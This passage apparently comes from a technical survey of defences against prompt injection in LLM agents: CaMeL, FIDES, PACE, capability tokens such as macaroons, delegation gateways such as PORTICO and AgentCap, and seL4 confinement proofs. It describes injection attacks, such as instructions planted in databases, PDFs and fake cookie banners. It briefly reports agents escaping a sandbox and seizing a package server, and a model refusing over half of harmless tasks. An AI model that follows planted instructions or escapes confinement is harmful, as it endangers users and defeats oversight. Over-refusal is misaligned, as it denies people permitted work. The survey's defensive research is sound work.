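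Other groups have since run it with different models and adaptations. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, includes a run on the older set of attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran only the ordinary tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested three models and reported the most successful group of attacks for each:

| Run | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Task success |
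|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | GPT-4o | 0% | 53.6% |
| SecureClaw | not given here | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 49 of 97 (50.5%) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen-3.8-27B | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.1% | 60.0% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.1% | 57.0% |

The last two rows conflict with the others, and Li and colleagues do not explain why in their main text. If their adaptation kept the two models apart, injected text could not have added a tool call, so the successful attacks must have used data that the policies allowed through. Otherwise, the adaptation was flawed. Either way, the zero result applies only to particular sets of policies and attacks.

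The drop in completed tasks has several causes. In 22 of the 97 tasks that Nikolaou and colleagues ran, the program did not do what the user wanted, a problem that a better planner might fix. Policies blocked another 17 tasks even though there was no attack.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a benchmark of industrial tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

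AgentDojo has become a weak test. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, unprotected GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks. They caution that this doesn't show the model is immune, since attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in large trials. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the setting with attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found bugs and flawed success measures in the benchmark. A simple filter that rewrites tool results stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks, but the filter is another model and offers no guarantee of security.

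### One agent's data as another's instructions

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, where the experimenters had planted an instruction to e-mail them to an outside address. The coordinating agent's program, written in advance, put the summary, including the planted instruction, into a message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a call to send the e-mail.

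The proposed fix divides each message between agents into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and tagged variables, which hold everything else and are hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. In the adapted AgentDojo, average attack success was 12.9 per cent with no defence and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent. Dividing the messages lowered it to zero but reduced success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. These tests used no policies on data, so they measured only whether planted text could change which calls the agents made.

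### FIDES and the choice of one step at a time

A program written in advance can't easily react to what its tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planning model choose one call at a time. When a tool returns a field that is less trusted than the conversation so far, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents. It can also query an isolated model about the variable. If the planning model has to see the contents, it can inspect the variable, but the whole conversation is then labeled untrusted.

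FIDES checks two policies before a tool call. The first requires a consequential action to result from a trusted conversation, and the second allows data to go only to people permitted to read it. The first policy can apply to just the choice of tool and recipient, so the body of a message can still contain untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks the agent to look through three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. To find out whether there is a request, the planning model sends the isolated model a yes-or-no question and reads the answer. The software restricts the answer to those two values, so the e-mails can pass at most one bit to the planning model. A policy may allow that much untrusted influence where it would refuse free text. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the software passes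 to the calendar tool without showing it to the planning model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The averages below give the four sets of tools equal weight:

| Planner | Genuine attack successes | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 50% |

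The policies stopped the attacks with both planners, and hiding the data let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policies had prevented. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner with policies grew from 8 to 16 points.

The security result relies partly on knowing the attacks in advance, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real deployment has no such list of attacks. They also left the restricted answer types out of this experiment, so it did not test the yes-or-no method. The formal guarantee covers data copied from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes.

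### Planning clicks on an unseen screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The privileged model never sees the screen, so it has to write a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call compares the description with a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

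The paper tested its protected system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without protection, the protected system solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The paper's claim to retain up to 57 per cent of performance rests on the five-attempt figure. Somebody would have to recognise the successful attempt, and a failed one may already have changed something. A small open model scored 24.4 per cent without protection. With protection, it scored 22.0 per cent on one attempt and 29.0 per cent when allowed three, so its apparent improvement depends on the extra attempts.

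Planted text could no longer add an action, but it could affect which branch the program took. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The program already contained a step for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Checks against the page's code and checks by a second vision model did not stop every attack, even when the experimenters tolerated many false alarms.

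Data policies are little help when an agent acts by clicking on a screen. A policy can check the recipient in a call that sends mail, but a click has only screen coordinates, and the same click may close a window or make a payment. The token overhead was 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for a version of FIDES that consulted the planner at every step.

### PACE at the last step before a call

PACE, which Li and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets the planning model read untrusted text and intervenes when it proposes a call. They designed it for agents that load tool descriptions and reusable instructions written by strangers, because these also reach the planner. It makes two checks:

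- Path confinement keeps a graph of which values came from where. If an untrusted or secret source has a path to a dangerous effect of the proposed call, it looks for the cheapest way to cut that path, usually by blocking the call.
- Effect verification derives permissions from the user's authenticated request, with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. It then checks every declared effect of the call against them.

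Path confinement and effect verification can give different results for the supplier reply. Path confinement would tend to block the reply because it depends on an outsider's message, but it would pass effect verification because the user had asked for a reply to that address. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, effect verification can restore a call that path confinement has blocked. Their proofs about cut paths cover a stricter version that they did not test.

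The experiments used eight benchmarks, with instructions planted in tool results, web pages and tool descriptions, among other places. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks before and after adding PACE, for the worst group of attacks in each case:

| Benchmark | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 48.0 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 5.1 | 100.0 → 8.1 |
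| AgentDyn | 32.5 → 0.0 | 19.5 → 0.1 | 19.5 → 0.0 |
| ASB | 88.5 → 0.4 | 74.1 → 10.5 | 81.1 → 8.8 |
| WASP | 19.1 → 7.1 | 9.5 → 0.0 | 4.8 → 0.0 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced | 79.1 → 0.0 | 52.3 → 3.1 | 50.5 → 30.8 |
| MCPTox | 32.5 → 0.0 | 56.5 → 2.6 | 86.9 → 2.7 |
| PASB | 85.0 → 0.0 | 92.5 → 5.0 | 97.5 → 2.5 |
| MSB | 38.8 → 2.5 | 100.0 → 3.8 | 98.8 → 3.8 |

PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, task success fell by at most three points. Without a defence, GPT-5.6 Luna had an attack success rate of 100 per cent on AgentDojo, compared with zero for GPT-5.5 in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues. The two tests used different models, set-ups and attacks, and a low rate for one kind of attack is evidently a poor guide to the rate for others.

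To find out which part of PACE did the work, Li and colleagues ran 1,167 cases on Qwen with the parts switched on and off. A third part, boundary adaptation, adjusts how the system carries out a decision, for instance by repairing a call instead of refusing it:

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
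| Path confinement | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect verification | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Effect verification and boundary adaptation | 0% | 66.2% | 0% | 31.7% |
| All | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

Path confinement alone was secure here mainly because it blocked almost everything. Most of the useful protection came from comparing effects with the user's request. Adding path confinement to the other two parts changed little on these two benchmarks. Using all three parts together halved task success on AgentDyn, so the three-point limit did not hold for the selected cases.

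Li and colleagues also used software to search for attacks that would get past the defence. With 50 attempts at each of 30 AgentDojo cases, it succeeded in 21 cases without PACE and in none with it. Because there were so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11 per cent. The test used one model, and every target was an action outside the user's request, the kind effect verification is designed to block. It did not test whether an attacker could misuse an action the user had requested.

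### Wrong values in permitted fields

The supplier's message can still cause the CaMeL program above to send a wrong reply. Line 5 tells the quarantined model that the user needs 40 boxes, but the model also reads the supplier's message, which may cause it to write 400. The policy allows the reply because the recipient is correct and the supplier is permitted to read it. Costa and colleagues give a similar example for FIDES, in which an e-mail causes the isolated model to return an empty summary.

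A stricter policy could require every argument to come from a trusted source. The privileged model could comply by writing the body itself, as "We need 40 boxes", because the number is in the user's request. Neither message could then change the order. This works only if the user knows the answer in advance. If the supplier has asked about the delivery address instead, the assistant's reply will still give the number of boxes.

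### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

If the supplier writes that only 35 boxes are left, the right next step may be to ask the user, check the stock or write to another supplier. A program fixed in advance can take that step only if its author foresaw the case, and each added branch is another that outside text can trigger. FIDES can let the planner see a choice from a short list, such as "accept", "refuse" or "ask the user", which limits the outside text's influence but does not remove it.

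Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on data in this way, including 5 per cent of the office tasks and 44 per cent of the banking tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, as it is designed to. Its labels can't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from a planted demand for money, because both are instructions in a file that somebody else may have written.

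### Errors in labels and policies

In one FIDES run, a wrong label went unnoticed. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid the transactions' descriptions but labeled their amounts and dates as trusted. The model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading its description, and no policy blocked the change. Anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so an outsider could have triggered the change.

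A policy that checks each tool call separately can also miss problems with the sequence of calls. CaMeL's program is written before any tool runs, so other software can check the whole program in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite set of states and checks rules about order, such as "obtain approval before disconnecting a computer". It caught all seven unsafe plans in a security-office scenario, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL couldn't enforce. CaMeLoT also can't check facts that are known only once the program is running, such as who has access to a file.

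The code that enforces the policies may also have flaws. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python inherits features that make programs hard to analyse, and recommends a small language built for the purpose.

Someone still has to write and maintain the policies, which CaMeL's developers list as a limitation. Willison welcomed the design but was nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. The alternative is to ask the user for approval whenever a policy refuses a call. In Nikolaou and colleagues' experiment, users would have been asked at least once in each of the 17 harmless tasks that the policies blocked. They would probably approve nearly all such requests, as users do in Claude Code.

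## Granting and withdrawing an agent's authority task by task

The harness gave the mail assistant 21 references for one morning's work. If the assistant keeps them after sending the reply, an instruction planted in an afternoon message can still get the model to access the morning's mail. Authority should therefore end with the task that justified it. A forwarder can revoke a reference inside one system, but an agent's tools usually belong to many separate services, which recognise credentials sent over a network.

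### From request to revocation

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the network company Cloudflare, describes a nightly agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. With that example filled in, a task-scoped grant goes through these stages:

1. A user or a scheduler requests a task.
2. Trusted software issues a grant. It covers only what the task's template, the requester's own rights and the organisation's rules all permit. The nightly agent gets at most ten minutes, one report, two ledgers, a tool for opening support cases with the processor, and a fixed-format message to the finance team.
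3. The grant can become narrower during the task. Widening it requires a new task.
4. The agent may delegate part of the grant to a sub-agent, a separate agent that does part of the work.
5. Before each call, a gateway outside the model compares the operation, its target and its arguments with the grant. It then executes exactly the request it checked, which avoids the race that defeated early Unix sandboxes.
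6. The grant expires when the task ends or the time runs out.
7. If something goes wrong earlier, the gateway revokes the grant and refuses further calls.

Many companies instead give agents the kind of key they would give a payroll system. Silverlock points out that such keys outlive the agent's task and remain in memory, logs or environment variables, where someone can reuse them.

### Macaroons

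A web service usually recognises a user by a bearer credential, such as a session cookie or access token, which works for whoever presents it. The mail assistant's original token was a bearer credential, so anyone with a copy could open all 5,000 messages until the session ended. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer credential that carries its own restrictions, called caveats.

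The construction uses HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The service chooses a secret key K and an identifier for the token, then computes the first signature as HMAC(K, identifier). To add a restriction c, the holder uses the previous signature as the key and computes HMAC(previous signature, c), then appends c to the token and replaces the old signature with the new one.

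For the mail assistant, a chain might look like this:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 88")                           whole account
s1 = HMAC(s0, "time < 10:15")                       until 10:15
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")                   reading only
s3 = HMAC(s2, "received = 7 October")               20 messages
s4 = HMAC(s3, "sender = orders@supplier.example")   1 message
```

The mail server keeps K and gives the harness the identifier and s0. The harness adds the restrictions without contacting the server. The harness uses the token ending in s3 for the summary and gives the token ending in s4 to a sub-agent that handles the supplier's message. The sub-agent's token contains the identifier and all four restrictions in plain text, but none of the earlier signatures.

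When a request arrives, the server starts from K, recalculates the chain and compares the result with the signature on the token. It then checks that the request meets every restriction. If A(n) is the set of requests that a token with n restrictions allows, then:

```
A(n) = A(n − 1) ∩ {requests that satisfy restriction n}
```

An intersection can't be larger than either of its parts, so adding a restriction never widens the token.

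Suppose the sub-agent tries to get the other 19 messages. If it deletes the last restriction, the token will need the signature s3, which the sub-agent can't calculate from s4. If it changes the date, every later signature changes, and the sub-agent would need s2 to calculate the new ones. If it appends "sender = anyone", the server still applies the earlier restriction on the sender.

The reply needs another token, which the harness derives from s1 by adding "operation = send" and the supplier's address. The chain doesn't record whether a token has been used, so the server or the gateway has to count uses to limit this token to one message.

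A thief who copies the s4 token can use it only to read one message, and only until 10:15. Another restriction can tie the token to one network address. The harness should keep macaroons, like any other token, away from the model.

A restriction can also require fresh confirmation from another service, for instance that the user is still logged in. The holder must then fetch a second macaroon, called a discharge, which may be valid for only a few seconds. Every macaroon derived from the restricted one inherits the requirement, so the other service can revoke them all by refusing to issue discharges.

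On the 2.33 GHz server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while a public-key signature took 458. In their Python prototype, adding a restriction took about 55 microseconds and verifying a token took about 96. However, only a service with the key K can verify the token, and anyone with K could also forge one.

### Passing a grant to a sub-agent

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) applies macaroons to groups of agents. In its example, a user asks for the salary of a project's leader, and an orchestrating agent divides the work among others. Many systems identify the user with a JSON Web Token, a signed record of who the user is and what they may do. An agent can only pass on the whole token, so the agent that looks up the project could also open personnel records. OAuth, the most widely used authorisation standard, has an extension for exchanging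 a token for a narrower one. However, as *AIP* (2026) points out, only the authorisation server can narrow a token, so every delegation requires a call to it.

With CAPMAS, each agent adds restrictions to a token locally. In the designers' tests, this took about half as many network calls as OAuth's exchange and a third of the bandwidth, and narrowing a token was 30 times faster. The central server still issues the first token and holds the key, so services must ask it to verify each token that an agent presents.

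*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the grants in a table inside trusted software. Each grant lists a purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further levels of delegation it allows. A sub-agent's grant may not exceed its parent's on any of these. For example, if an agent summarising a contract delegates the formatting, the formatter may return text only to the user. A request to add an outside web address to the formatter's grant fails before the formatter starts.

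Revoking a grant in DelegateGuard also disables every grant derived from it. This matters in systems that queue work, because a sub-agent may start after the user has cancelled the task. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two open models on 45 cases each that contained planted instructions. The models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 cases respectively, and DelegateGuard blocked it every time. In 90 longer conversations, it reduced the leakage rate from 84 to 20 per cent, and the agents still completed every task.

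The checking software can be short. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a token broker of about 160 lines of Python. The broker blocked four attacks that had succeeded without it, including the reuse of a stolen token and the takeover of a sub-agent. It did not use a model to make its decisions.

### PORTICO and rights that outlive their purpose

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines coding agents that keep temporary rights for the whole task, and presents PORTICO, a gateway that withdraws those rights. In the main example, a developer asks an agent to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. A written contract lists what the agent may use immediately, what it may request and what it may never touch.

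1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the test command.
2. It requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing it. Each handle is an opaque reference that works only for this grant.
3. The agent edits the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO removes the handles from the list of options it shows the model. It can trust this result because it launched the tests itself.
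5. If the model tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses the call.

Only an event outside the model, such as a test result, a new phase of the workflow or a person's approval, can create, extend or reopen a grant. The model can't do so by writing that it needs one or that a subtask is complete.

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO with Qwen3-Coder 30B on 68 constructed scenarios, each run five times. In the first group, forbidden resources were within easy reach. In the second, many tasks required files outside the starting set. In the third, the agent read hostile or misleading material.

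| | Full access | Fixed list of tools | Sandbox | PORTICO | PORTICO without later grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden effects, resources in reach | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, extra files needed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 87% | 21% |
| Forbidden effects, hostile material | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the agent had only its starting rights and completed about a fifth of those tasks, which shows why it has to be able to request more. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation. They show that PORTICO enforced the contracts but don't establish whether the contracts were right.

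To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the two versions behaved identically until the grant closed. The agent then tried to reread the file, which PORTICO refused every time and the other version always allowed. In six more runs, the model received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle to write a file, change git data or contact a network host. PORTICO stopped all six attempts and the other version stopped none. These outcomes follow almost directly from the design, so they confirm that revocation works but don't show how often agents misuse old rights.

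Each grant adds a model turn, because the handles appear only on the next turn. The agent also completed fewer runs in the second group with PORTICO, 161 of 185, compared with 180 under the fixed list or the sandbox. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, the agent completed every task without a forbidden effect under every set-up, including full access, so those runs showed no security benefit. Revocation reduced completion more clearly in a further 42 combinations of task and model, where the agent completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when it kept its grants. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models did not request a new one.

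### IntentCap and the four sources of a grant

PORTICO's contract specifies which resources an agent may use, but a permitted tool may still receive an argument from the wrong source. PACE dealt with this by comparing a proposed call with the user's request. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) goes further by specifying which source may fill each field of a grant. Its system, IntentCap, uses short-lived grants called leases.

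In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue, a kind of task report, in the code repository `org/proj`. The lease for creating the issue draws on four sources:

| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The two files, the repository and any approval |
| Workflow instructions | The order of work: extract, save, report |
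| The tool's description | The arguments the tool accepts and the credential it uses |
| Results during the task | The values found in the tables |

A language model proposes the lease, and ordinary code checks it. The code accepts a repository name only if it appears verbatim in the user's request. If an attacker hides text in a PDF telling the agent to create the issue in `attacker/repo`, the code refuses the call because the user never wrote that name. The model may choose fewer files or a shorter lifetime than the user allowed, but it can't add a destination. The lease expires once the agent has created the issue, and a sub-agent can receive only a narrower lease.

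The text of the issue may come from the PDFs, since the purpose is to report on them. As with CaMeL, a permitted field can therefore still end up with a wrong value from outside text.

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on actions recorded from four benchmarks, including AgentDojo. It accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive actions it should have refused, and allowed all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they removed the distinction between sources, so that any source could fill any field, the checker accepted 3,593 of 3,823 actions it should have refused (94 per cent). Merging just two sources at a time let through 43 to 50 per cent, which is good evidence that separating sources matters in these benchmarks.

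In a replay, however, the agent can't respond to a refusal by trying something else. Zheng and colleagues leave attacks on a complete running agent, and attackers who adapt to the checker, for future work. They also haven't measured the delay, which may be noticeable because a model has to compose the leases.

### AgentCap and tokens tied to a session

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, issue a separate token for each call. Their gateway sits between the agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The model proposes a call and selects a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine then issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

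- The engine has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- The purpose is one that the policy permits for this tool.
- Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come solely from untrusted text.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds the tokens for any earlier steps that the policy requires, such as checking a balance before paying.
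- The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others held in the same session.

In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. It is signed and names the agent and session. Before forwarding the call, the gateway checks the signature, the agent's identity, the expiry time, the remaining uses and whether anyone has revoked the token.

An agent can delegate a token to a sub-agent in the same session. With a prime marking the sub-agent's token, the rules are:

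```
action' = action        resource' = resource
uses'   ≤ uses          expiry'   ≤ expiry
depth'  < depth
```

Depth is the number of further delegations allowed, so every chain must end. The gateway checks each link back to the original token, which prevents an agent in another session from using it. Unlike a macaroon's holder, an agent can't narrow the resource its token covers. If the token covers the whole mailbox, the agent can't delegate access to only one message, so the sub-agent needs a new token from the policy engine.

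An agent's trust score starts at 0.8, and every refused call or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7. Three in a row at the start reduce it to 0.274, at which point the policy engine suspends the agent. Each normal call closes only 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so an agent refused once at the start would need 79 normal calls before it could pay a bill. A planted sentence that provoked one refused call could therefore block payments until the score recovered.

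Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo's full set of attacks and on InjecAgent's 1,054 attack cases. The table shows results without and with AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
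| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Without any attack, task completion fell by 3 to 12 percentage points. Some of the remaining attacks only tried to change the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or reached a protected one through a field nobody had labelled as untrusted.

In separate scripted scenarios, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to broaden a delegated token's authority or reuse the token in an unrelated session. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds, verifying it took 80, and checking a chain of three delegations took 151. These delays are negligible compared with the time a model takes to produce a call.

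Each figure in the table comes from a single run. AgentCap's authors also wrote its policies by hand from the benchmarks' own tools and user tasks, which gave the policies an advantage, though they were finalized before the tests began. On AgentDojo, AgentCap completed more tasks than Progent, but a model generated Progent's policies during the test, so part of AgentCap's lead may reflect how well its authors knew the tasks.

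### Services that accept only broad credentials

A macaroon restricts the mail assistant only if the mail server supports macaroons. If the server accepts only tokens for the whole account, the gateway has to keep the token and enforce the limits itself. An agent that finds another copy of the token, or another path to the server, avoids those limits. Silverlock therefore also blocks network connections that bypass the gateway.

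The gateway then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and a particularly valuable target if it holds broad tokens for many users. OpenAI's package server also sat between its agents and the internet, and the agents took control of it. If the service itself checks narrow tokens, an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets only the tokens for current tasks. OAuth can produce such tokens where the service offers suitable categories, but a category such as "read mail" still covers 5,000 messages.

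A token tied to a key that only the harness holds is useless to someone who steals the token alone. Silverlock notes that DPoP, the current standard for this, covers a request's web address and type but not its contents. DPoP therefore can't show that the harness approved an order for 40 boxes rather than 400.

### Effects that revocation can't undo

Revoking an assistant's right to send mail does not recall messages it has already sent. If the assistant sends the wrong order at 10:04 and the user revokes the grant at 10:05, the supplier still has the order. A forwarding rule created during the task would also keep forwarding mail after the grant ended.

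PORTICO's guarantee assumes that the gateway handles one call at a time or checks the handle again immediately before the call takes effect. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that otherwise revocation stops only new calls, and a call that has already passed the check can still go through.

What the model has read also stays in its context after revocation, so the assistant can still quote a message it can no longer access. Silverlock therefore removes outgoing routes before the agent receives sensitive data. When the nightly agent requests the processor's report, the gateway holds the report back until it has removed the agent's access to the support tool and every control point has confirmed the change. If the agent later follows a note in a ledger and tries to attach the account history to a support case, the gateway blocks the attempt.

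Under this approach, the mail assistant would lose the reply reference before it reads the other 19 messages. It could still do both tasks, but it would have to answer the supplier before writing the summary.

### Agents that act for one another

Suppose one agent holds a token for reading today's mail and another holds one for writing to the supplier. If the first agent sends its notes to the second, the second can forward them to the supplier, even though neither agent has transferred its token or exceeded its grant.

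AgentCap can forbid combining reading and sending within a session, but it has no such rule across sessions, where agents might still exchange text through a shared service, as OpenAI's did. DelegateGuard treats a message between agents as a movement of data and checks its labels. But Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor can't stop leaks to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can see, such as the supplier's address, if the monitor checks neither the content nor the quantity of what the agent sends.

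An agent may also act for several people. Silverlock gives the example of an assistant in a shared channel where Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the assistant reads a document containing the figures on Alice's authority and later uses it to answer Bob, it leaks them without exceeding the permissions in any token. The company can restrict the assistant to what both may see, which makes it less useful to Alice, or run a separate assistant for each person, which means the assistants no longer share context. Silverlock concedes that nobody can yet solve this problem reliably from end to end.

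### Tests by the designers

The results for PORTICO, IntentCap and AgentCap come from each system's own designers, who also supplied the policies. Tests by other groups can give very different numbers, as they did for CaMeL. The comparison of AgentCap with Progent is useful because it used the same attacks for both, but it came from AgentCap's designers.

A company adopting one of these systems would have to write policies for its own tasks, and the published tests provide little evidence of how well that would go. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered the structure of 35 out of 36 contracts set aside for testing, which suggests that people writing contracts need not start from scratch each time, but those contracts came from the same collection as the templates. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long a contract takes to write and review, or whether two people would write the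 same one.

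## Whether confinement depends on the intelligence of the confined program

The rebuilt mail assistant's harness refuses any request for message 4,981 because that message isn't in its table. It does so whether the request comes from a three-line script or from a model much more intelligent than the engineer who wrote the harness. Lampson had this kind of limit in mind in 1973 when he set out to confine "an arbitrary program". He described confinement as a constraint that the system can impose on a program when it runs, rather than an intrinsic property of the program.

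Yet in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that would probably have held less skilled programs. A program's intelligence evidently affects some part of its confinement, even if it doesn't change the result of a table lookup.

### What a confinement theorem covers

A confinement theorem has this form:

```
if assumptions A hold, then
    for every program p:   effects(p) ⊆ B
```

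A confinement guarantee covers every program, including those nobody has written yet and those no human could write. Each can cause only the effects the system permits. The guarantee has no condition on the program's intelligence, so a cleverer program can't be an exception to it. A claim that a model usually declines harmful requests, by contrast, applies only to that model and has to be tested again when the developer changes it.

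A chess server similarly rejects a diagonal rook move from a grandmaster as reliably as from a beginner. The grandmaster still wins more games with legal moves, and a bug in the server could let either player make illegal ones.

### seL4's limits on writing and on authority

The best example of such a theorem concerns seL4, the capability kernel that researchers later tried to protect against timing leaks. In July 2009 its developers finished proving its functional correctness, meaning that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the effort at 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools, and the proof at 200,000 lines for about 8,500 lines of C. Researchers could then prove further properties using the much simpler specification, and the results would still apply to the code.

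In 2011 Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, added two theorems about security. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, sets out how a designer uses them:

1. The designer groups the system's threads and memory into components, and draws a graph of which component may read, write or send messages to which. This graph is the policy.
2. The designer shows that every authority in the system's current state appears in the graph, and that the graph meets certain conditions.
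3. By the integrity theorem, whatever the running component then asks of the kernel, the kernel changes only what the graph lets that component change.
4. By the authority confinement theorem, every authority in the resulting state still appears in the graph.

Write P for the policy, s0 for the state before a call to the kernel and s1 for the state after it:

```
s0 fits P   ⇒   P allows the change from s0 to s1
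s0 fits P   ⇒   s1 fits P
```

The second line supplies the condition for the next call, so both results hold after any number of calls. Neither line refers to the instructions the component runs.

Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks and must keep the networks apart. A copy of Linux, which is far too large to verify, routes the traffic. Each time the terminal changes networks, a small program called the router manager deletes that copy and starts a fresh one connected to the other network. The theorems establish limits on what Linux can do without requiring anyone to read its code.

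They don't limit the router manager. One condition on the graph is that the running component doesn't completely control another, but the manager completely controls the router. Somebody therefore has to verify the manager's code. In an AI agent, the model corresponds to the Linux copy and the harness to the manager.

### Nothing to deduce from

Integrity limits what a program can change, and confidentiality limits what it can learn. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel also enforces confidentiality. Their proof covers all 8,830 lines of C code in the kernel at that time. They assumed that all user-level code is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the configuration and code of the whole system, including the kernel. Only the contents of other partitions, the isolated parts of the system, are unknown to the attacker. This threat model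 includes agents that pool their discoveries, as OpenAI's did.

The property they proved is a form of noninterference. Suppose one partition contains a secret key and another, p, has no right to learn it. Imagine starting the system twice, in states s and t, with a different key each time but everything else the same:

```
if s and t agree on the scheduler's data and on
   everything that may inform p,
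then after n steps from s and n steps from t,
   p's contents are the same
```

If the memory and registers of partition p are identical whichever of two keys the other partition holds, no program in p can work out which key it is. A more intelligent program can draw more conclusions from the same evidence, but here it has no evidence about the key.

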